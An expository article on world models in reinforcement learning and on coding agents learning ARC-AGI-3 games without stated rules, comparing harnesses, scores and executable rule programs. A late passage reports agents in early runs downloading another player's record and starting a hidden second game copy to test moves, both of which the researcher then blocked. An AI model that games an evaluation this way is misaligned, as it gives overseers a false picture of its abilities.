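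They compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent, which has no forward model. They also gave MuZero self-supervised losses, which make it predict something besides rewards, values and policies. One loss reconstructs the screen. A contrastive loss trains the model to tell the screen that really follows from unrelated ones. A self-predictive loss makes it predict its own encoding of future screens, much like EfficientZero's consistency loss. On a scale from the lowest possible score (0) to the highest (1), the results on unseen levels were:

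| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a MuZero-style model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

Well over half of MuZero's lead over Q-learning came from learning a model, even without using it for search. The extra self-supervised losses added about as much again. In the game Chaser, MuZero's latent state no longer contained the character's exact position when predicting five steps ahead, while the version with reconstruction kept it. Self-supervision hardly helped with only 10 training levels, but it helped a lot with 100 or more.

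For new goals, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, in which a robot arm does jobs such as pushing an object or picking it up. The physics stays the same from task to task and the reward function changes. The agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then faced new ones. The table gives success rates:

| Training tasks | Test | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Same tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
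| 10 | New tasks, no practice | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 | New tasks, 10 million steps of practice | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Same tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| 45 | New tasks, no practice | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 45 | New tasks, 10 million steps of practice | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference when agents attempted new tasks without practice. After practice, agents trained with reconstruction performed slightly better, but they failed about as often while learning. Pretrained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch.

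Anand and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the weak transfer. The training data covers mainly what the old tasks required. A model trained on rewards and values may over-represent features that mattered for those tasks. The agent still has to discover the new reward, even if its model predicts the physics well. It also sees only 15 frames of history, which may be too little to infer the task. Procgen and Meta-World differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the type of generalisation. Still, the physics stayed the same across Meta-World's tasks, whereas a game with new rules would also change the dynamics that the model has to predict.

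### The case for training on many games

Perhaps ten or 45 tasks are simply too few. The argument for much broader training goes like this:

1. Games share structure. Objects move, walls block them, and touching things has effects.
2. A short stretch of play is enough to show which rules a new game has.
3. A network trained on many games reuses the shared structure and does not just memorise each game.
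4. So it will predict a new game well after a short stretch of play.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, describe human learning in similar terms. With two levels of knowledge, their Bayesian formula becomes

$$P(\Omega_1, \Omega_2 \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega_1)\,P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2)\,P(\Omega_2)$$

Here *e* is what the player has observed, Ω₁ is a model of this particular game, and Ω₂ is general knowledge about games. Suppose an agent knows from experience that one in ten box games lets the player pull boxes. It can find out whether a new game does by stepping away from a box once. An agent without that knowledge would also have to consider that the box might vanish or turn into a wall, and that the result might differ from cell to cell.

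Several groups have trained world models on many games or tasks and held some out. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, built JOWA, a transformer trained on recordings of 15 Atari games to predict screens, rewards and action values. Using these predictions to search two steps ahead raised its score on those games from 50.8% to 78.9% of human level. They then fine-tuned JOWA on five other games.

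*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) presents Newt, an extension of TD-MPC2 trained on 200 tasks, including robot control, 19 small arcade tasks and 27 Atari tasks. Newt mostly receives exact measurements instead of images, along with a written instruction for each task. The follow-up, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026), presents a model in the style of Dreamer 4 that learned from video of 200 tasks and plans with the cross-entropy method.

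| Model | Held out | Practice on each held-out task | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOWA | 5 games | 5,000 recorded expert moves | 0.647 | 0.181 without pretraining |
| Newt | 20 tasks | None | 0.192 | 0.013 without pretraining |
| Newt | 20 tasks | 100,000 steps | 0.868 | 0.480 without pretraining |
| Video model | 10 tasks | None | 0.276 | 0.118 for random play |
| Video model | 10 tasks | 50 episodes chosen by curiosity | 0.325 | 0.362 with 50 expert episodes |

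The scales differ between models (JOWA's is relative to a deep Q-network), so the rows show gains only within each model. Pretraining helped every time, but the two models tested without practice scored below 0.3 on a scale that goes up to 1. The strongest results needed either expert recordings or 100,000 steps.

### How much do games share?

Newt did poorly on Atari, often scoring about the same as an agent that only imitated demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect the Atari tasks are too different from one another, since many of the games share little beyond their controls.

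JOWA's result suggests that the games share something, but it is hard to say what. JOWA may have carried over rules, or only a good way of processing Atari screens. The 5,000 moves also came from expert play, so JOWA could have learned which actions are good without predicting the game especially well.

A held-out game may also closely resemble the training games. JOWA's five held-out games run on the same console as the other 15 and use the same 18 joystick actions. One of the video model's unseen tasks, catching a ball in a cup, comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, and the training data included other tasks from that suite. The arcade suite that Hansen and colleagues built has 22 tasks but only 14 environments, so two tasks can differ in little more than the goal. Some "unseen tasks" are therefore closer to new layouts or new goals than to new games.

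### Can a short history identify the rules?

Learned forward models can adapt to new games within a narrow family. Guo and Liu's transformer, given neighbourhoods as input, needed only eight frames of an unfamiliar cellular automaton to continue it almost perfectly. However, the automata's rules all have the same form, and the frames showed them applied all over the grid. In ARC-AGI-3 games, Onoda and colleagues' transformer failed to learn 38% of the rules within 100 occurrences.

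A model cannot learn a rule from its history if the rule never came into play, however long that history is. These models' histories are also short, covering eight time steps for JOWA and 24 for the video model.

The goal can be harder to identify than the rules. In one set of Newt's robot tasks, the measurements look the same whichever object the robot is meant to move. Written instructions resolve this ambiguity, and they raised Newt's average score on its training tasks from 0.371 to 0.438. They worked much less reliably for new objects. On unseen pushing tasks, Newt succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction named the object correctly and 21% when it wrongly called the object a cube, a word from Newt's training. On picking tasks, the false name cut success from 10.5% to zero. Newt had evidently not learned to treat the object's name as a replaceable part of the instruction.

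### Reuse or memory?

Hansen and Wang give the clearest evidence of memorising. When their video model encoded an unseen maze and reconstructed it, the player and the goal could appear in the right places while the walls came from a different maze in the training data. This happened before the model had predicted any steps, so any plan based on that reconstruction would be for the wrong maze. The model failed in this way even though an unseen maze is only a new layout, the easiest of the three kinds.

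The problem also appeared outside mazes. Hansen and Wang measured, in decibels, how accurately the model redraws a screen; each 10-decibel drop means ten times the squared error. The model scored 38.9 on training tasks and 17.1 on unseen ones, about 150 times the error. Four ready-made image encoders, trained on far larger collections, did about equally well on both sets, at 31 to 37 decibels. After fine-tuning on 50 episodes per task, the model's own encoder reached 38.0 on the unseen tasks. The failure to encode new games accurately therefore looks fixable, with either a more general encoder or new data.

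Planning scores depended heavily on how those 50 episodes were played. With expert or human play, the score rose from 0.276 to 0.362. It fell to 0.228 with random play and to 0.163 with episodes in which the agent did nothing, even though the redrawn screens improved greatly in both cases. An agent in an unfamiliar game starts out with data much closer to random play than to expert play. The scores are averages based on three test episodes per task, so small differences between them mean little.

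Curiosity-driven exploration recovered much of the loss. The agent simulated candidate plans and carried out the one whose predicted latent states changed most when the model turned them into an image and encoded them again, a sign that the situation was unfamiliar. This gave 0.325 without an expert. Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors depend mainly on which situations the training data covers. Collecting more data could therefore help, but the finding counts against the third premise, because a model that had learned reusable rules should depend less on having seen each situation.

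### When games get in each other's way

Adding more games can also make a shared model worse. Suppose a network is trained on both the ordinary corridor and the version with pulling, with no input identifying the game. For the same screen and the same move left, the box follows in the pulling version and stays in the ordinary one. With equal data from both, the best single prediction is a 50% chance that the box follows, which is wrong in both games.

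Training can fail even when the network could represent every game. Each game's data produces a gradient, the direction in which the weights should change, and training adds these gradients together. Two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Suppose an easy game's gradient has length 4, a hard game's has length 1, and the cosine is −0.5. Along the hard game's direction, the combined step is 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, so the update makes the network worse at the hard game.

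Pu and colleagues trained UniZero on eight Atari games at once. It soon mastered Pong, but in Seaquest its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. At the same time, many of the network's units stopped responding to anything, and the numbers in its latent states grew out of control. Telling the network which game it was playing did little to prevent this.

Their remedy, in ScaleZero, was a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. On 26 Atari games, the human-normalised scores were:

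| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 26 separate UniZero models | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One shared UniZero model | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One ScaleZero model | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, reached a similar design from a different starting point. A shared version of the agent STORM failed to train on the same 26 games, even when given a label for each game. A single agent with specialised transformers, and separate image encoders for groups of games, averaged 110.4% of human level and took up half the storage of 26 separate STORM agents, which averaged 114.2%.

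Both remedies let games share less. This makes sense when the aim is to play 26 known games, but it helps less with a new game, which has not been assigned to a group and which the router has not been trained on. Neither study held out any games, so nobody knows how well these models would work on a new one.

Games also differ in what the buttons do and how much points are worth. JOWA uses the full set of 18 joystick actions for every game, while Newt pads each action to 16 numbers and marks the ones that have no effect. Both give the network a common format, but the same button may still fire in one game and jump in another. JOWA reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1, so its planner treats a 10-point coin and a 1,000-point treasure the same. Newt keeps the sizes on a logarithmic scale, but it needs a separate discount factor for each task because some tasks last much longer than others, and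 the agent has no way to be told in advance how long an unfamiliar game will last.

### Newly invented games

Because held-out games often resemble the training data, the obvious solution is to invent new ones. Ying and colleagues propose tests built from "novel games", in which the rules, the properties of objects or the goals are hidden at first and may change during play. New levels of a familiar game don't qualify, and neither do chess, Go and the classic Atari games, partly because the internet is full of advice on how to play them.

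They want games that ordinary people can pick up quickly, so that human players provide a standard. Some games should depend on physics and others on guessing what another player intends. Some should come with instructions or demonstrations, and others with nothing. Scoring should take account of how an agent explores, what its internal model contains (where possible), and how much practice it needs, so that a high score after a million steps would count for little.

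Because the games must be intuitive to people, they are guaranteed to share structure with the everyday world and with other games people have made, so the first premise is partly built into the test. An agent that did well would show that it can learn the kind of game people invent, but not that it can learn arbitrary rules. Ying and colleagues accept this limit because they want to measure human-like adaptation. They also leave open whether an agent needs a world model to do well. A large enough network might instead adapt by recognising patterns from varied training, and researchers could not tell from the score alone which method an agent had used.

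Designing new games by hand takes a lot of work. Suggested alternatives are to change the board, rules or goal of an existing game, combine two games into one, or have language models write new games for people to check. Lehrach and colleagues' variants of chess and tic-tac-toe are examples of the first method, though their agent also received the rules in writing.

Ying and colleagues point to AutumnBench, the games used to test EMPA, and an early version of ARC-AGI-3 as steps in this direction. ExplorationBench, from 2026, applies a related idea to an invented programming language. All of these benchmarks become less novel once they are public, because developers can train on them. Even a suite's unpublished games are not entirely new to an agent that has practised on the public ones. Ying and colleagues therefore want a benchmark that keeps producing new games. Onoda and colleagues' transformer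 shows why a fixed collection is not enough. Each ARC-AGI-3 game it faced had new rules, but it had already learned from other games in the suite, which use the same 64 by 64 grid.

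## Coding agents on games with no stated rules

A coding agent is a general language model that can write files and run code. Unlike Onoda and colleagues' transformer, it starts an ARC-AGI-3 game without a forward model learned from other games in the suite. As it plays a game for the first time, it writes down the rules as it understands them, often as a Python program, and corrects them when the game does something unexpected.

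### The games and the score

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests for AI, introduced a set of turn-based games without instructions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of available actions. It isn't told what the actions do, which cells belong together or how to win. The games rely only on "core knowledge", meaning basic ideas such as objects and counting, and not on language or facts about the world.

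Each game has several levels. An agent that loses can restart the current level, but the restart counts as a move. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes the games as deterministic Moore machines, where the current state determines the screen, and the state and action together determine the next state. Different states can produce the same screen, as in the corridor.

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the agent's moves on each level with a baseline set by people playing the game for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level within that level's baseline. If two levels have baselines of 10 and 100 moves and an agent takes 20 and 40, it loses points on the first level, even though its total of 60 moves is below the combined baseline of 110.

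A score of 100% is also well above what a typical person achieves. People can solve every game, but *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Presumably many testers left some levels unfinished or needed more moves than the baseline.

Anyone can play the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total. The foundation describes them as an easier demonstration set. It holds back a semi-private set, on which it tests commercial models itself, and a fully private set. It wants researchers to base claims about generalisation on these two held-back sets.

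### From 0.51% to 100%

A language model needs a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and access to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and shortens long conversations so that the model can still use its earlier work.

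The table shows the best results from ARC Prize's own tests. The figures for March and July come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, those for September from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for December from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December:

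| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | none reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | none reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. With the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months, so the newer model was much better too. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

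### What the model remembers between moves

Two early models scored close to zero on the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. In some replays, the model correctly noticed what an action did but misunderstood how the whole game worked. In others, it mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished a level without learning anything that helped with the next.

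OpenAI found that the official harness was another cause, because it threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 screens fit within that limit, whereas one of the most efficient agents so far needed about 266 moves per public game.

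OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning, and it used compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary, instead of dropping old messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it isn't clear which setting mattered more.

A company has an obvious interest in blaming the test for its model's low score. But ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games show the same effect:

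| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Constantin notes that, with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. The most likely explanation is that Astra used much of its extra reasoning to recover what the Standard harness had discarded.

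A language model's weights don't change during a game, so anything it learns about the rules has to be stored as text in its reasoning, notes or files. If the harness deletes this text, the agent loses most of its forward model.

Some harnesses add much more than memory. In a test The Decoder reported at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-crafted harness on a game it knew, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize keeps its own harness generic partly to prevent this kind of help and to make comparisons between models fairer. OpenAI replies that tests should use the settings companies use in their products. For the study of forward models, OpenAI has the better case, because an agent that keeps losing its findings can't show how well it would have used them.

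### Writing the game as a program

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that keeps its findings in a Python program. OpenAI's coding agent Codex does all the problem-solving, while a simple script passes it observations and standard prompts. Its workspace starts with empty templates for the game's transitions, for converting between screens and states, and for a planner. The agent then works in a loop:

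1. It plays some moves and writes a program to reproduce what it saw.
2. A verifier replays the recorded moves through the program and compares the predicted screens with the real ones.
3. The agent simplifies the program, replacing special cases with shared rules.
4. The planner searches the program for moves that complete the level. A second verifier checks that the planner can also solve earlier levels inside the program.
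5. A plan executor plays the plan in the real game, one move at a time. It stops at the first screen that differs from the prediction and saves the difference.
6. The agent repairs the program and runs the verifier again.

Rodionov's agent receives repeated prompts to make its code shorter and more general. This simplification is a proxy for minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation is the one that compresses the observations most, counting the length of the explanation itself. The agent doesn't calculate any of these lengths.

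Suppose this agent plays the corridor without its lamp. It moves left, then right, then left three times. Its program reproduces all five moves, with walls, steps and a push, but has no move limit. The planner returns a plan to move right twice. The program predicts that the first move will bring the player up to the box, but the game ends instead, and the executor stops.

Two repairs now fit the whole record, and the verifier accepts both. Either the sixth move loses, or walking up to a box without pushing it loses. Neither is obviously simpler, so the agent has to test them in the game. After a restart, it can play right, left, right, which brings the player up to the box on the third move. If the game continues, walking up to the box can't have caused the loss.

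Rodionov ran the agent once on each of the 25 public games. With GPT-5.5 it completed 15 games and scored 58.12%, and with GPT-5.4 it completed eight and scored 41.29%. GPT-5.4 did better on some games, however. It scored 100% on ft09, where GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%, and completed seven of the nine levels of wa30, where GPT-5.5 completed four. GPT-5.5 had scored below 1% with ARC Prize's harness, but that was on the harder semi-private games, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the program.

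Schema, Zeng and colleagues' harness, follows much the same loop and treats choosing what to model as a separate problem. The agent must decide which coloured cells form objects and which properties to track before it can write code for how they change. Schema tests each program on the complete history, uses only programs that pass to search for plans, and cancels a plan's remaining moves when a prediction fails. It also runs experiments, like the restart in the corridor, to decide between competing explanations.

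Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Reruns raised both figures. If a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again, with Fable 5 in place of Opus or with more reasoning effort for Sol, and kept the better result.

Rerunning low-scoring games and keeping the better score raises the average even if the agent is no more likely to do well on the second attempt. Suppose an agent is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game. Its average is 80 with one attempt, but 90 if it gets one retry after a 60 and keeps the better score. Lehmann and colleagues report that another agent, PRO-LONG, scored 94.6% in a single pass with Fable 5 and 97.4% after selective reruns.

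### Does the program do the work?

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, simplification and replay, so no one could tell from its score which of them helped. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four variants to separate their effects. The textual variant keeps a written description of the rules. The executable variant must also maintain a program. The simplification variant adds the prompts to simplify that program. The verification variant adds a fixed program structure, verifiers and the requirement to reproduce recorded screens exactly.

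Each variant played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5 at each of two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 playthroughs. Every variant scored higher with GPT-5.5 and with more effort, and these gains were often larger than the differences between variants.

Requiring a program didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the textual variant beat the executable one at both effort levels. A program takes time to maintain, and a wrong one can mislead the agent's planning. Simplification improved on the plain executable variant in three of four settings, but not in the weakest one. The verification variant performed best in all four, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources.

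Maintaining a program therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the agent also tests it. Rodionov's experiment can't confirm this, because no variant had verification without simplification, and the verification variant also received templates that could have helped on their own. The textual variant could still run Python at any time, so the experiment compares agents that must maintain a program with agents that may write one. It provides little evidence about agents that can't use code.

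With GPT-5.6 Sol, the differences nearly disappeared. At maximum effort, the textual variant completed every public level with 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The verification variant used fewer than half the baseline's moves and scored about 99%. It also completed every level with less reasoning effort.

### When to build a model

Tycho, the agent of Lehmann and colleagues, can build a program for each game but doesn't have to. The program contains a state with freely chosen variables, transition rules, a function that draws the screen, and another that predicts wins and losses. Lehmann and colleagues compared four policies for using it, each in one run of the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8:

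- The agent reasons directly, without a maintained model.
- The agent writes and maintains the model itself.
- The agent asks a second agent, the builder, for a model or a repair when it wants one.
- The system starts a repair automatically whenever the model fails a check against the history.

The agent that could request a model on demand scored highest, at 88.49%. Automatic repair scored 83.07%, even though it produced programs that reproduced the observed transitions much more accurately.

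Here too, an accurate model may not lead to strong play. Replay tests whether a program reproduces the moves already made, not whether it contains the right goal or whether consulting it would change the next move. A program could reproduce every step and push in the corridor and still predict a win for reaching the left wall, if the agent had never tested that prediction.

However, the gap of 5.42 points is weak evidence by itself. Over 25 games it adds up to about 136 points, so two games that one run completed efficiently and the other failed entirely would more than account for it. Swings of 40 points on a single game occurred in Rodionov's runs.

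Automatic repair did poorly even though Rodionov's verification variant succeeded, and the difference may lie in how strictly each system required repairs. Rodionov's prompts told the agent to run the verifiers, but nothing enforced this, so the agent could ignore a harmless mismatch. Tycho's automatic policy would order a repair even if the program had only failed to predict a change in a decorative part of the screen, and that repair would have no bearing on the next move.

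Lehmann and colleagues then used the winning policy with two stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100% with one run per game. Opus 5 completed all 183 levels in 6,641 moves, 61% fewer than the combined human baselines.

In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison of policies with two OpenAI models (the Sol and Astra versions of GPT-6.2) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), running each combination of policy and model three times. Every combination averaged at least 98.68%, including those without a maintained model. Scores on the public games were now too close to distinguish the policies, so they compared moves and costs instead.

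Both GPT-6.2 models needed fewer moves with an executable model. The Claude models didn't build one unless prompted, and what reduced their moves was automatic repair. The best policy therefore depends on how the language model tends to behave, and the earlier result against automatic repair doesn't hold in general.

The cost of playing fell much faster than the number of moves. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 100% in 6,626 moves for about $31. Less than four months earlier, Opus 5 had needed almost the same number of moves and cost $2,986.

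### Models kept in notes

An agent without a program may still have a forward model. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an example ARC Prize published from the game s5i5. One note, which begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", records the level, a hub's orientation and the lengths of a mechanism's parts. Other notes list which control performs which operation.

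These notes contain a state and rules for changing it, which is what a forward model needs. Astra has to apply the rules in its own reasoning, whereas a Python program would apply them exactly and with very little compute. Marcus, who has long argued for symbolic world models, calls the result vindicating but asks how robust the ability is. Researchers routinely check how accurately programs predict games, but nobody has yet done this for Astra's notes.

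PRO-LONG appends every observation, action and outcome to one log, which a coding agent searches with ordinary text tools and Python. It does not require a model, but its agents sometimes wrote transition programs and breadth-first searches unprompted. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, used this design. It cites the finding that PRO-LONG needed 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses, one of them Schema, to reach similar scores.

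Results from OpenAI's settings, PRO-LONG's log and Rodionov's textual variant all suggest that a capable language model that can consult everything it has seen will often work out the rules and plan without being required to write a program. Rodionov's results also suggest that a program with exact replay still helps weaker models.

### Familiar games and leaks

Most of these comparisons come from the public games. ARC Prize lists scores on these games as self-reported on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and does not normally verify them. The training data of newer language models may also include the games. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games, Rodionov concludes only that agents have saturated the public set. Researchers also developed the harnesses partly by using these games. Rodionov developed the first agent mostly on one public game, and Lehmann and colleagues improved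 Tycho by studying its earlier runs.

Agents with access to a computer can also find ways around the test. In early versions of Rodionov's setup, agents could sometimes recover a game's real name, and one appears to have downloaded a record of someone else's play. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there, where they didn't count. That copy would have served as a perfect forward model, so the agent would no longer have needed to learn one. Rodionov discarded the results from those versions, then hid the names, cut off internet access and blocked second copies.

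Scoring software can also be wrong. Lehmann and colleagues found that the published evaluator for an agent called AERA treats wins and losses alike, and the agent records both as solved.

ARC Prize's semi-private results partly resolve this doubt. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% there, on games that nobody had published, so its success can't come from memorising the 25 public ones. Language models can evidently learn new games. But neither Rodionov nor Lehmann and colleagues ran their controlled comparisons on hidden games, so the benefit of a maintained program on such games remains unmeasured.

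Coding agents have played hidden games in ARC Prize's 2026 competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Entries run offline on limited hardware, which rules out large hosted models. ARC Prize reports that The Duck, a small open model from Tufa Labs that plays by writing and running Python, won the first interim prize in June. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs also won the final contest, with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

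*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The winner's score may come from a different set of games. The agent tests its ideas about the rules with short batches of moves. It keeps confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read after its conversation has grown too long for the model's memory. An agent that forgets its rejected ideas may repeat the same experiment. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, including compressing a model of 176 billion parameters to run on a single graphics processor and, in one of the submissions, switching after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning.
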